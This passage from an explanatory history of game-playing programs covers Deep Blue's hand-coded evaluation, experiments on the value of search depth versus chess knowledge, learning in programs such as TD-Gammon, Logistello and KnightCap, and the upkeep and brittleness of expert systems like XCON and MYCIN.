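Personal computers were a few years behind, and they had their first successes against Kasparov in fast games. In May 1994 the commercial program Fritz, running on a new Pentium processor, tied with him for first place in a tournament of five-minute games in Munich. Kasparov won the play-off 4–1, according to The Independent's *Chess*. That August, Chess Genius eliminated him in the first round of a knock-out tournament in London, where each player had 25 minutes per game. The program won one game and drew the other.

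Richard Lang, a British programmer, wrote Chess Genius alone, having started it as a hobby in 1981. According to the Independent's *How Kasparov beat a Genius*, it cost £89 and searched 100,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium. Eight years earlier, a program had needed a Cray supercomputer to search that fast. Kasparov disliked hearing the game described as a win for machine over man, saying he had been playing "a machine prepared by other human beings". He beat the program 1.5–0.5 in Cologne the following year, although it was running on a processor a third faster.

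The short games made the machines look stronger than they were, as they had in the 1970s. Jackson, in *Computers*, wrote that the human advantage counts for more as games get longer. That was still true in 1998, when Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost the faster games against the program Rebel 4.5–1.5 but won the two at normal speed 1.5–0.5.

A commercial program also upset Deep Thought 2, a special-purpose machine, at the 1995 world computer championship in Hong Kong. But in early tests of Deep Blue's chips, a single chip beat two of the best commercial programs in all ten games, even though a hardware fault had slowed it to about their search speed. Over 40 games the chips scored 95 per cent. Hsu did not think these results showed much about the chips' strength against people, because the chips had kept winning by exploiting the same serious weaknesses in the commercial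 programs.

Desktop programs kept improving after IBM left computer chess. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two shorter matches with computers in 2003. In 2006 Kramnik lost 4–2 to a later version of Deep Fritz without winning a game. He had been given a copy of the program to practise with, so the objection about preparation does not apply, but he lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move. The computer had two ordinary Intel processors and searched about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average.

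In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, which would have been slow for a chess machine in 1983.

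## What chess knowledge was written into the machines, and how much did it matter?

The phone program that won in Buenos Aires searched less than an eighth as many positions per second as Belle had, yet it played far better chess. Some of the improvement came from better search methods and some from better chess knowledge. The share due to knowledge is hard to measure because nobody knows how to double a program's knowledge and test the effect, as engineers can with speed.

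### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue's chess chip recognized about 6,400 features in the 1996 match and about 8,000 in 1997. These counts overstate the number of separate chess ideas, because a feature could be as simple as a knight on one particular square, and giving every kind of piece a value on every square takes 768 numbers. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, also lists far more elaborate features, including pins, trapped pieces, blockades and control of the squares around the king, and calls the whole evaluation function probably more complicated than any in the computer chess literature.

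Hsu designed these circuits without being much of a chess player. According to his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, his rule was to include every evaluation term from the chess books and then add terms for every known weakness of computers. The books didn't cover those weaknesses, because computers go wrong in ways that people don't. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked on the project, suggested improvements, and some of the features new in 1997 addressed problems from the first Kasparov match or from practice games against Benjamin.

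Campbell and colleagues used a table called "rooks on files" to show how one of the more elaborate features worked. A file is a column of the board. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is most useful on an open file, which has no pawns, and less useful on a half-open file, where only an enemy pawn blocks it. It may do very little behind its own side's pawn.

The chip scanned the board one file at a time with a row of eight small circuits, one for each square. An example with invented conditions and values shows how this kind of lookup works. Suppose the circuits find a white rook and check whether White has a pawn in front of it, whether Black has a pawn on the file, and whether White could open the file by exchanging its own pawn. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a rook that faces only a black pawn gives 010. The chip uses 010 as an address in a small memory and reads the value stored there,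 perhaps 0.15 of a pawn. Address 000, a fully open file, might hold 0.3, and address 100, a rook stuck behind its own pawn, might hold 0. Address 101 might hold 0.1, because White can open the file later.

Shannon's formula scored each feature separately and added the points, whereas a table can hold a different number for every combination of features. A table was also easy to correct, because the team could write a new number into the memory without needing a new chip.

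The value of the file also affected king safety, because a rook on an open file is more dangerous if the file leads to the enemy king. Before a king had castled (a special move that takes it to one side of the board and puts a rook beside it), the chip rated its safety in three places: the king's side, the queen's side and the centre. It then added the ratings, weighted by how easily the king could castle each way and which place was safest. For example, if Black's king rates −0.2, −0.9 and −0.6 in those places and can easily castle on the king's side, the weights might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of −0.35. If White's rook then takes an open file on the king's side, the first rating might drop to −0.5 and the total to −0.56, so White gains another 0.21 of a pawn. The chip also scaled king safety by the pieces left on the board, since an exposed king matters much less after the queens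 have gone.

In an ordinary program, each extra feature takes time and so reduces search depth. Deep Blue largely avoided this problem because its circuits worked in parallel. Its evaluation function used about 66,000 logic gates, compared with 52,400 for the move generator. But the chip applied its full knowledge only to some positions. A fast evaluation, which took one clock cycle, covered the large and simple terms. The slow evaluation took eleven cycles and contained most of the finer judgments, including the scan of the files.

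The chip skipped the slow evaluation when the fast one had already shown a lead too large for it to overturn. Such leads are common because a full-width search tries every move, including the bad ones. In a 12-ply search, 60 to 90 per cent of positions are out of balance by more than a pawn. Only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow evaluation, which is still about 19 million a second at the average speed of the 1997 match.

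### The opening book and Hitech's patterns

Deep Blue often played the first moves of a game without calculating. Benjamin and other grandmasters had compiled by hand a book of about 4,000 opening positions, each with a move that Deep Blue played at once when the position came up. The team had the machine check these positions in overnight searches, and chose openings that led to the kind of game Deep Blue played well. The book was smaller than the library of 5,000 positions in Chess 4.0, the Northwestern program of 1973, but its entries were prepared with more care. When a position was not in the book, statistics from grandmaster games biased the search towards moves that had done well before.

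Hitech had far less hardware, and Berliner made up for this by changing its knowledge as the game went on. Before each search, a program on the host computer examined the position and selected the patterns likely to matter. It loaded these into special circuits, which checked for them in every position the search reached. With few pieces left, for example, such a machine can drop its patterns for sheltering the king and load others for bringing the king into play. But the patterns are chosen from the position at the start of the search, so they may not suit positions deeper in it. If the queens are off the board eight plies later, the machine may be judging an endgame with middlegame patterns.

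### What another ply was worth

Regan points out that machines had few chances to play the best people, so their designers had to forecast the effect of more speed. In the 1970s they compared the tournament results of different programs and estimated that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. But those programs differed in their chess knowledge as well as their depth. Thompson removed that difference by playing copies of Belle against each other and varying only the depth.

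*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects these and later experiments. In 1982 Thompson ran 20 games between each pair of neighbouring depths from three to eight plies. The deeper copy gained an average of 246 rating points per ply, which corresponds to a score of 80 per cent. A second experiment, in which every version from four to nine plies played every other, gave 217 points per ply. Later tests on the programs Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk gave between 195 and 228.

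Belle needed about six times the speed for each additional ply, which is 2.58 doublings, so a gain of 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of hardware speed. Two other experiments measured the gain per doubling directly and found larger gains. TechMate, running on home computers, gained 156 points each time its thinking time doubled, and Zugzwang gained 109 each time its speed roughly doubled. Much faster modern programs gain less. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives an estimate of 50 points per doubling for about 2004 and closer to 30 for 2014.

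All the early experiments had too few games. A lead of 200 rating points predicts a score of about 15–5 over 20 games, but by the usual statistical formula, that score is compatible with a true lead anywhere from about 40 to 480 points. Belle's matches could therefore show that depth helped a great deal, but not whether the ninth ply helped less than the fifth. Heinz estimated that detecting such a difference required at least 1,000 games per match, and played that many with Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time.

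| Depths compared (plies) | Games | Deeper copy's score | Draws | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 |

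The gain from searching one more ply halved between seven plies and twelve. The deeper copy lost roughly one game in nine throughout, but draws replaced more of its wins as depth increased. In chess, a player who is slightly worse can hold the draw, and two strong programs seldom make a mistake large enough to lose. In the final of a 2014 computer championship that Regan describes, only 11 of 64 games had a winner.

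These figures do not transfer directly to Deep Blue. Fritz pruned some lines and extended others, so searching to twelve plies did not mean examining every line to that depth. Heinz also tested only Fritz, and wanted others to repeat the experiment in case the result was peculiar to that program.

### Why matches between copies mislead

Two copies of a program that differ only in search depth share the same evaluation function and therefore the same errors. If both overvalue a bishop, neither will exploit the other's mistake. The deeper copy can also predict its opponent's play very well, because it calculates with the same formula one ply further. A grandmaster has different knowledge and can aim for positions where another ply makes no difference. A program that gains 200 rating points against a copy of itself may therefore gain much less against people.

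The distortion can be large in modern programs. According to the forum post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the developers of Stockfish measured a gain of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 by playing new versions against old ones. The gap is 379 points on a rating list that includes many different programs, so matches within one family of programs exaggerated the improvement by two-thirds. This is only a parallel to the Belle experiments, because the two Stockfish versions differed in more than search depth.

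Matches between copies of the same program can also fail to show when deeper search starts to help less. In Othello and checkers the benefit of each extra ply shrank, but in chess the deeper copy kept scoring roughly 80 per cent. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that the benefit shrinks in chess too, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that the effect does not show.

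As a rough calculation, suppose the extra ply lets the deeper copy exploit a mistake on one move in 15. Over a game of 65 moves, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one such opportunity. If the benefit halves, to one move in 30, the chance is still 89 per cent and the match score hardly changes. If it halves again, the chance drops to 66 per cent and the decline becomes obvious in the score. Heinz did not think the evidence of Junghanns and colleagues would pass strict statistical tests. Yet Heinz found that the benefit of an extra ply clearly declined at greater depths in a strong program, which is what their explanation predicts.

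The checkers results had a similar weakness. In a post to a computer chess forum, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) calculated that 40 games at each depth were too few to prove diminishing returns for the checkers program Chinook, but concluded from a repeat of the experiment that the original claim seemed correct.

Another method, which requires no games, is to give a program a few hundred positions and count how often searching one more ply changes its choice of move. Heinz reports that Crafty's choice changed in 15 to 17 per cent of positions at each ply from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline. This does not necessarily contradict the Fritz result, because the new move need not be much better than the old one. At 14 plies the program may often be choosing between two good moves.

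### What the knowledge was worth

In 1990, Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Campbell and Ebeling published the most direct test of knowledge against search. They removed much of Hitech's chess knowledge to make a second version, Lotech, and ran both at every depth from four to nine plies. This gave them twelve players, and each played 16 games against each of the others, for a total of 1,056 games. According to Heinz, Hitech gained an average of 195 rating points per extra ply and Lotech gained 232.

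Lotech, which had less chess knowledge, gained more rating points per ply on average. Over the five steps from four plies to nine, it gained about 1,160 points and Hitech gained about 975. If those averages are right, Hitech's extra knowledge was worth about 185 points less at nine plies than at four. Heinz judged the experiment too small for firm conclusions. The matches were very short, at 16 games each, although each version played 176 games in total.

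The result agrees with Berliner's conclusion from his work on Hitech that the further a program can look ahead, the less detailed its knowledge needs to be. An isolated pawn, for example, is a weakness mainly because the opponent may eventually win it. A program that searches four plies has to rely on a penalty for the pawn in its formula, while one that searches twelve will sometimes find the moves that lose the pawn and needs the penalty only when the loss is beyond its search.

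Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, described a trade-off in which a program can make up for less knowledge with more search, or the reverse. They tested this on chess, Othello and checkers, using a measure they called the "noisy oracle". They concluded that the steady gain per ply in earlier chess experiments was misleading because it came from the game and the programs, not from the trade-off itself.

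Search and knowledge interact, however. Guid and Bratko had three programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how the benefit of deeper search diminishes depends partly on the quality of the evaluation function. A figure such as "200 points per ply" therefore always describes search with a particular body of knowledge.

Some kinds of knowledge helped a great deal, including the very simple chess knowledge behind quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement from James Gillogly's 1978 thesis, in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search typically makes the tree two to four times larger, whereas four more plies can make it up to a thousand times larger.

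Deep Blue's chip, slowed down, won ten games against commercial programs. Speed cannot explain those wins, so the games are also evidence about the value of chess knowledge. Hsu calculated from them, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger in play between machines. By Belle's figures, a sixfold increase in speed would bring the same gain. The search methods also differed, so some of the 200 points may not have come from the evaluation function.

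Human games suggest that an evaluation function should contain much more than a count of the pieces. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* describes a 1989 study in which Hartmann examined 62,965 positions from grandmaster games to see which features separated winners from losers. Material mattered more than any other single feature, but the other features together contributed about as much. The study does not show how much of this knowledge has to be written into a program, since a program can discover some of it by searching.

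### When experts made the machine worse

Adding correct chess knowledge does not always improve a program. Schaeffer (1984) tested whether a program could have too much of it by playing programs with different amounts of knowledge against each other. In the 1991 panel discussion recorded by Levinson and colleagues, Hsu reported that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without any significant improvement, and that the machine occasionally played worse afterwards. Hsu thought the experts had introduced their prejudices along with their expertise.

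Another possible reason is that a program may need different weights than a person does. Chess maxims partly summarize tactics that people cannot calculate in full. If a program already calculates those tactics, applying the full penalty for an exposed king may count the same danger twice.

Hsu wanted what he called an almost "knowledge-free" machine, but his proposal still used some expert knowledge. He trusted experts to name the important features of a position more than he trusted them to choose the numbers. An expert would tell the machine that isolated pawns are important, for example, and statistics from a large collection of good games would then set most of the penalty.

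Schaeffer drew a different lesson on the same panel, saying that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer did not understand at all, and that making the machine a thousand times faster would not help. If each extra ply takes six times the work, a thousandfold gain in speed adds fewer than four plies to the search. A fortress, in which the weaker side has built a position that the stronger side cannot break into, shows why that may not be enough. The search finds plenty of moves that keep the stronger side's extra material, so the program goes on reporting an advantage that it can never use. Hsu built circuits into Deep Blue's chip to recognize some simple fortresses.

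The matches against people gave the strongest reason to add knowledge. Hsu had first wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. But Deep Thought, he wrote in his slides, was a grandmaster in tournaments and not in matches. A tournament opponent meets the machine once, while a grandmaster in a match returns day after day, learns from the machine's mistakes, and will "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". A gap in the evaluation function that does little harm on average can then lose the machine a point in every game. Berliner's principle about looking ahead does not cover this case, because it concerns how much knowledge a program needs in general, and an opponent like Kasparov looks for the exceptions.

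After the 1996 match, Hsu therefore put chess knowledge ahead of speed in the chip's design. He estimated that more work on the software could have made the 1997 system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on knowledge. At 77 points per doubling of speed, they gave up between 77 and 155 points of strength, at least against other machines. This nearly reversed Hsu's 1991 position, but he still needed to know only whether a feature was important, because the team could adjust its weight later, mostly by hand and sometimes by automatic fitting.

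We cannot tell from the 1997 result whether the choice was right. Deep Blue searched about 170 times as many positions a second as Deep Thought, enough to search 2.9 plies deeper. Deep Thought's American rating of 2552 equals about 2450 on the international scale. If each ply had still added 200 points, speed alone would have taken Deep Blue to about 3020. If each had added only 100, roughly what Heinz found at eleven plies, it would have reached about 2740. Its performance rating against Kasparov was 2875, which leaves about 135 points for better knowledge and search extensions on the second assumption and none on the first.

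## Did these chess programs really contain no learning?

Deep Thought and Deep Blue both involved some learning. Deep Thought's builders fitted its evaluation weights to master games. Deep Blue's builders set most of its weights by hand, but they drew much of its opening knowledge and a few weight corrections from data.

### How Deep Thought got its weights

Deep Thought's evaluation function had about 120 weights, and in 1990 Hsu and colleagues believed it was the only major chess program that tuned its own weights. They collected 900 master games and defined the best weights as those that made the machine choose the masters' moves most often, a definition they admitted was arbitrary.

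One of their two methods was hill climbing. The program set one weight to some value, searched five or six plies from every position in the collection, and counted how often its choice matched the master's. It then changed the weight slightly and counted again. If the number of matches rose, it kept moving the weight in the same direction until the number stopped rising. Tuning every weight this way would have taken years, so the team used hill climbing only for a few difficult weights.

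Andreas Nowatzyk's method took a few days and adjusted all the weights together. It assumed that the position after a master's move is usually better than the positions the master could have reached with other moves. Because the evaluation function multiplies features by weights and adds the results, the gap between two positions has the same form:

score(chosen) − score(rejected) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

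Each d is the difference between the two positions in one feature. The method assumes a size for the gap, then uses least squares to find the weights that come closest to producing it, which means the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors over all the comparisons.

Suppose, in an invented example with two weights, that every chosen position should score 0.2 of a pawn more than the rejected one. In one comparison, the master's move puts a rook on an open file, which suggests that the file is worth 0.2. In another, the move avoids an isolated pawn, which suggests a penalty of 0.2. In a third, the master accepts an isolated pawn to get the open file, so the file should be worth 0.2 more than the penalty. No two numbers satisfy all three conditions. Least squares gives about 0.27 for the file and 0.13 for the penalty, which misses each target by about 0.07.

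Hsu and colleagues judged the result "no worse, if no better" than the hand-tuned functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but thought it was still behind those of the best commercial programs, which had taken many years to develop. Fitting had therefore saved labour, but it did not make the machine evaluate positions better than its rivals. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* reports that the team also found that agreeing with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing well. This is probably because masters choose many moves for reasons that none of the 120 weights can express, and the fit distorts the weights to account for those moves.

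This was learning in the sense of fitting to data. But people chose the features, the games and the measure of success, and the machine did not adjust itself after its own wins and losses.

### What Deep Blue took from data

Campbell and colleagues describe two automatic tools they used on Deep Blue's evaluation function. One applied hill climbing to selected features of the 1996 machine to find those whose weights never settled on a value. The team suspected that these features needed more context to be useful, so a person examined them. As a result, the team significantly changed the features for piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files.

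The other tool used comparison training, a method from the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro. The program compares the position after an expert's move with the position after an alternative, and adjusts its weights so that the expert's choice scores higher. The team tried this on the weights for pawn shelter, the protection that pawns give their king. The hand-set values turned out to be systematically too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues cite "some evidence" that this improved the machine's play.

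The extended book drew on far more data, a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. For each opening position, the program computed a bonus or penalty for every move played there. The bonus was higher if many grandmasters had chosen the move, if strong players had chosen it recently, if it had led to wins, or if a commentator had marked it as good. If a move had a bonus of 10 points, a tenth of a pawn, Deep Blue would play it unless its search found another move more than 10 points better. The largest bonuses were worth half a pawn. If one move's bonus was far above the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching, and in the second game of the 1997 match it did so eight times in a row.

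The extended book is harder to classify than the pawn-shelter weights. Its bonuses came from data, so different games would have produced different bonuses. But the team wrote the formula that combined the factors, and nothing adjusted it to predict better, so the result was closer to a table of statistics than to a fitted model.

### Exact knowledge from backward calculation

Deep Blue also had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and some positions with six. Most came from Ken Thompson, who had used the same technique to study queen against rook.

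The calculation starts from checkmate and works backwards. The computer lists every position in an ending and marks as lost those in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Captures and pawn promotions lead to different endings, so the computer has to complete the databases for those first.

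Deep Blue's endgame databases stored only one bit for each position, to record whether it was lost. The program used its evaluation function to choose the most promising of several drawn positions. The databases mattered little against Kasparov. Only the fourth game of the 1997 match came close to needing them, and the chess chips already recognized the relevant draws.

These databases held far more endgame knowledge than any person had, but a computer had worked it all out from the rules, so none of it counts as learned.

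### Learning in checkers, backgammon and Othello

Machine learning in games is older than any of these chess machines. Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel supplied the rules and a list of properties that might matter. He also fixed the principle that having more pieces is good. If he had reversed that principle, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away.

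One of Samuel's methods was to store positions with their scores. If a three-ply search ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program effectively looked six plies ahead. Another was to adjust the weights so that the score of each position agreed better with the scores of the positions that followed it.

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. According to a chapter by Jonathan Schaeffer reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament record did not support that description. He lost after making an elementary mistake in a drawn position, even though the program later made a blunder that should have let him draw. Nealey won a six-game rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two world championship contenders won all eight of their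 games against the program.

Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon came much closer to the top. Its evaluation function was a neural network, a formula built from many simple units whose connections have adjustable weights. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how the network trained by playing against itself, starting from random weights. After each move, the program changed the weights w by

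Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the network's estimate of the result at move t, and the sum runs over all the positions so far. The term ∇Yₖ shows how the estimate for position k would respond to a small change in each weight. If the program's estimate of its chances falls from 0.6 to 0.5 after a move, the earlier estimate was probably too high, so the formula lowers it by a small step whose size depends on α. It also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, and if λ is 0.7, each step further back gets 70 per cent of the previous correction. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next estimate.

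TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 practice games with only the raw board as input. This matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which made TD-Gammon much stronger. The first version with these features lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games, and was ahead until the last game. The strongest versions of TD-Gammon therefore combined learned weights with some hand-coded knowledge.

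Three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 on an ordinary PC. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes its evaluation function, which had about 1.2 million weights. Michael Buro chose groups of squares, such as the eight along one edge. Each square can be black, white or empty, so an edge has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements. He used least squares to fit a value for each arrangement that mattered, based on several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Logistello searched ahead much as a chess program does, but it had too many weights for anyone to set by hand.

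### Why chess was harder

Chess programs that learned did much worse. The most ambitious was Morph, which grew out of a design by Levinson (1989) for a program that would become a good player simply by playing itself. Levinson and colleagues describe how Morph started without the values of the pieces and stored patterns of pieces attacking and defending one another. After each game, it added new patterns, deleted others and changed their weights. It looked only one ply ahead. According to Chess Programming Wiki, it could beat human novices after 3,000 to 4,000 games against GNU Chess, a free program. Walker and Levinson later reported a peak online rating of 1457 for an improved version.

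NeuroChess used a neural network and the same family of learning methods as TD-Gammon. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes how Thrun gave it features that Hans Berliner had designed and a database of 120,000 expert games. It won about 13 per cent of its games against GNU Chess when both used the same search. NeuroChess won 11 out of 2,400 games when it searched two plies and GNU Chess searched four.

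NeuroChess also brought its queen to the centre in the first few moves, which is a beginner's mistake. Grandmasters usually put a queen there only when it is safe, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning. The program learned this correlation but not that it depends on the queen being safe.

KnightCap was the most successful of the three. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (1999) applied the learning rule to the position at the end of the best line the search had found, instead of the position on the board. They set every weight except the piece values to zero and let the program play fast games on the internet. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games over three days. In a later comparison, hand-coded weights performed perhaps 50 to 100 points worse than the learned ones.

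To learn well, KnightCap needed good starting weights and good opponents. When Baxter and colleagues gave all its weights the same value, its rating began at about 1250 and had reached only 1550 after more than 1,000 games. A copy that trained for 600 games against itself scored 11 per cent against the version trained online, a gap of about 360 rating points. A chess program playing itself tends to repeat similar games because it has no dice to force it into new positions, as a backgammon program does. Self-play could still work for simpler problems. Don Beal and Martin Smith used it to learn piece values alone, and in each of five trials, a program using the learned values won a match against one using the usual textbook values.

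But faster programs that searched more deeply routinely beat KnightCap decisively. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better weights could easily make up for the shallower search, because the evaluation function would have to recognize tactics without calculating them. Search depth matters less in backgammon because nobody can search far. There are 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400.

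A chess program therefore needed an evaluation function that was fast as well as accurate, and neural networks were slow. Sebastian Thrun's network took about 100 times as long to run as a good linear function. By Belle's figures, a slowdown of that size would lower a program's rating by about 500 points. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that many students' theses had confirmed this.

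Slowness cannot be the whole explanation, because Logistello's learned function was only a set of tables, which a program can look up quickly. Buro also had better training data than chess could offer. An Othello game fills the board within about 60 moves, so a program can calculate the exact result of many late positions and learn from them. For most chess positions, the best available guides were a master's opinion or the result of the game, which a later mistake by either player might have changed.

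Testing new weights also took a long time. In *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions*, David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2017) considered a method that keeps 100 versions of a program and breeds new ones from the best. If each version plays ten games per round, with a minute per side, 50 rounds take about 70 days. They avoided this by training their versions to reproduce the scores of Falcon, an existing grandmaster-level program. The training took 442 seconds, and the resulting program finished sixth at the 2008 world computer championship. But Falcon's own evaluation function had been tuned by hand, and they said this was still true of all the top programs.

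A faster machine, by contrast, reliably improved a program's play without any of these difficulties.

### The same border in expert systems

Some expert systems learned too. Meta-DENDRAL, the companion to Stanford's chemistry program, took as input the mass spectra of molecules and their structures, which chemists already knew. It worked out which broken bonds could have produced each peak, then looked for general rules that explained many peaks at once. It rediscovered some known rules and found new ones for a family of steroids. The team published the new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. Chemists still chose the terms for its rules and specified which kinds of bond were unlikely to break.

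Ross Quinlan developed the learning method ID3 in the late 1970s to solve a chess problem set by Donald Michie. The task was to decide whether the side with a knight, facing a rook, would lose within a given number of moves. ID3 builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. At each step, it chooses the question that best separates the lost positions from the safe ones. Suppose there are 50 lost positions and 50 safe ones. ID3 would prefer a question that puts 45 lost and 5 safe positions in one group, and the rest in the other, to a question that puts 30 lost and 20 safe positions in one group.

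A computer had already worked out the correct verdicts for Quinlan's examples by exhaustive calculation, and ID3 learned from them. Quinlan had to devise the questions himself. Rules for playing a whole ending were harder to obtain. On the 1991 panel that Levinson and colleagues recorded, Tony Marsland said that getting a program to deduce such rules from a perfect database was still an open problem.

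### A scale of learning

The table runs roughly from the systems in which people made most of the choices to those in which data did.

| System | What people chose | What the data set |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, R1 | The rules, and in MYCIN their strengths | Nothing |
| Endgame databases | The method of calculation | Nothing; all entries follow from the rules of chess |
| Hitech, Cray Blitz | Features and weights | Little or nothing |
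| Deep Blue | Features, most weights, main opening book | Bonuses in the extended book, corrections to pawn-shelter weights |
| Deep Thought | Features | About 120 weights |
| KnightCap | Features, starting values of the pieces | Nearly all the weights, eventually several thousand |
| Samuel's checkers program | A list of possible features, the value of extra pieces | Which features to use, and their weights |
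| Logistello | Groups of squares | About 1.2 million weights |
| NeuroChess, TD-Gammon | Layout of the network, many of its inputs | All the network's weights |
| Meta-DENDRAL, ID3 | The terms for describing each example | The rules or decision tree |
| Morph | The general form of a pattern | The patterns and their values |

Deep Blue contained some learning, but most of its evaluation function was hand-coded and its search did not learn. The chess programs that learned the most were the weakest, with Morph last in the table and lowest in the ratings. In backgammon and Othello, however, the strongest programs of their time used learned weights.

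## Where did hand-coded systems stop working, and why?

The rules of chess do not change, so what a programmer wrote about pawns in 1973 was still true in 1997. But computer parts change all the time, so XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, needed new knowledge whenever Digital brought out a disk drive or a cabinet.

Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, gives about 750 rules for the version Digital received in 1980 and 2,500 for 1983. The total had reached 6,200 by 1987, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of the rules changed every year. That is some 3,100 rules a year, about four times as many as the 1980 version contained. Writing that many at Michie's rate of two finished rules a week would occupy about 30 people full time. Changing a rule is usually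 quicker than writing one, so Digital needed fewer people than that for the continuing maintenance.

New products account for only part of the growth. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, broke down the first 2,500 or so rules that Digital added. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the program to new tasks, such as planning where the cabinets would stand. The other half corrected or refined what the program already did.

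Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program, because most of them knew little about artificial intelligence and none knew the language it was written in. The company later set up a 14-week course for its maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

The rules also interfered with each other. Each one acted on a layout that earlier rules had produced, so a new rule could apply in a situation that an old one used to handle. A correction sometimes meant redesigning a whole group of rules. With 750 rules, about 281,000 pairs could in principle conflict, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million could. XCON's division into stages kept most of those pairs from interacting, but Soloway and colleagues still found the program increasingly difficult to change. Digital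 responded by rewriting it in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

Despite these problems, Soloway and colleagues called XCON's performance satisfactory, and Bobrow and colleagues thought it well worth the expense of upkeep. Three earlier attempts to automate the same job with conventional programming had failed, partly because their code was even harder to change. But Digital could spread the cost over the thousands of expensive machines it configured each year, which a company with a smaller problem could not do.

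### Why specialists could not just write it all down

Digital faced the same knowledge acquisition bottleneck as MYCIN's builders. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary account of XCON's early years, reports that the company's experts could explain the ordinary cases but rarely thought of the exceptions until the program printed a faulty layout. Because such exceptions emerge one mistake at a time, the rarest emerge last.

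Sometimes no single specialist has all the knowledge a system needs. Xerox built Pride, a program to help engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Its builders found that some engineers could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. They concluded that some knowledge would always be missing, so they made Pride an assistant that relied on the engineer when it had no more advice to give.

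### Brittleness

John McCarthy gave a well-known example of brittleness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of the diarrhoea long before then. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so the advice was dangerous only to someone who relied on the program alone.

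As Bobrow and colleagues point out, MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it, and rules like its own often do not specify where they stop being valid. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, describes a related weakness. A definition (all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods), a causal fact (streptomycin can cause deafness) and a coincidence in one hospital's records could all take the same if-then form. The program could not distinguish them, although the definition holds everywhere and the coincidence may not hold in the next town.

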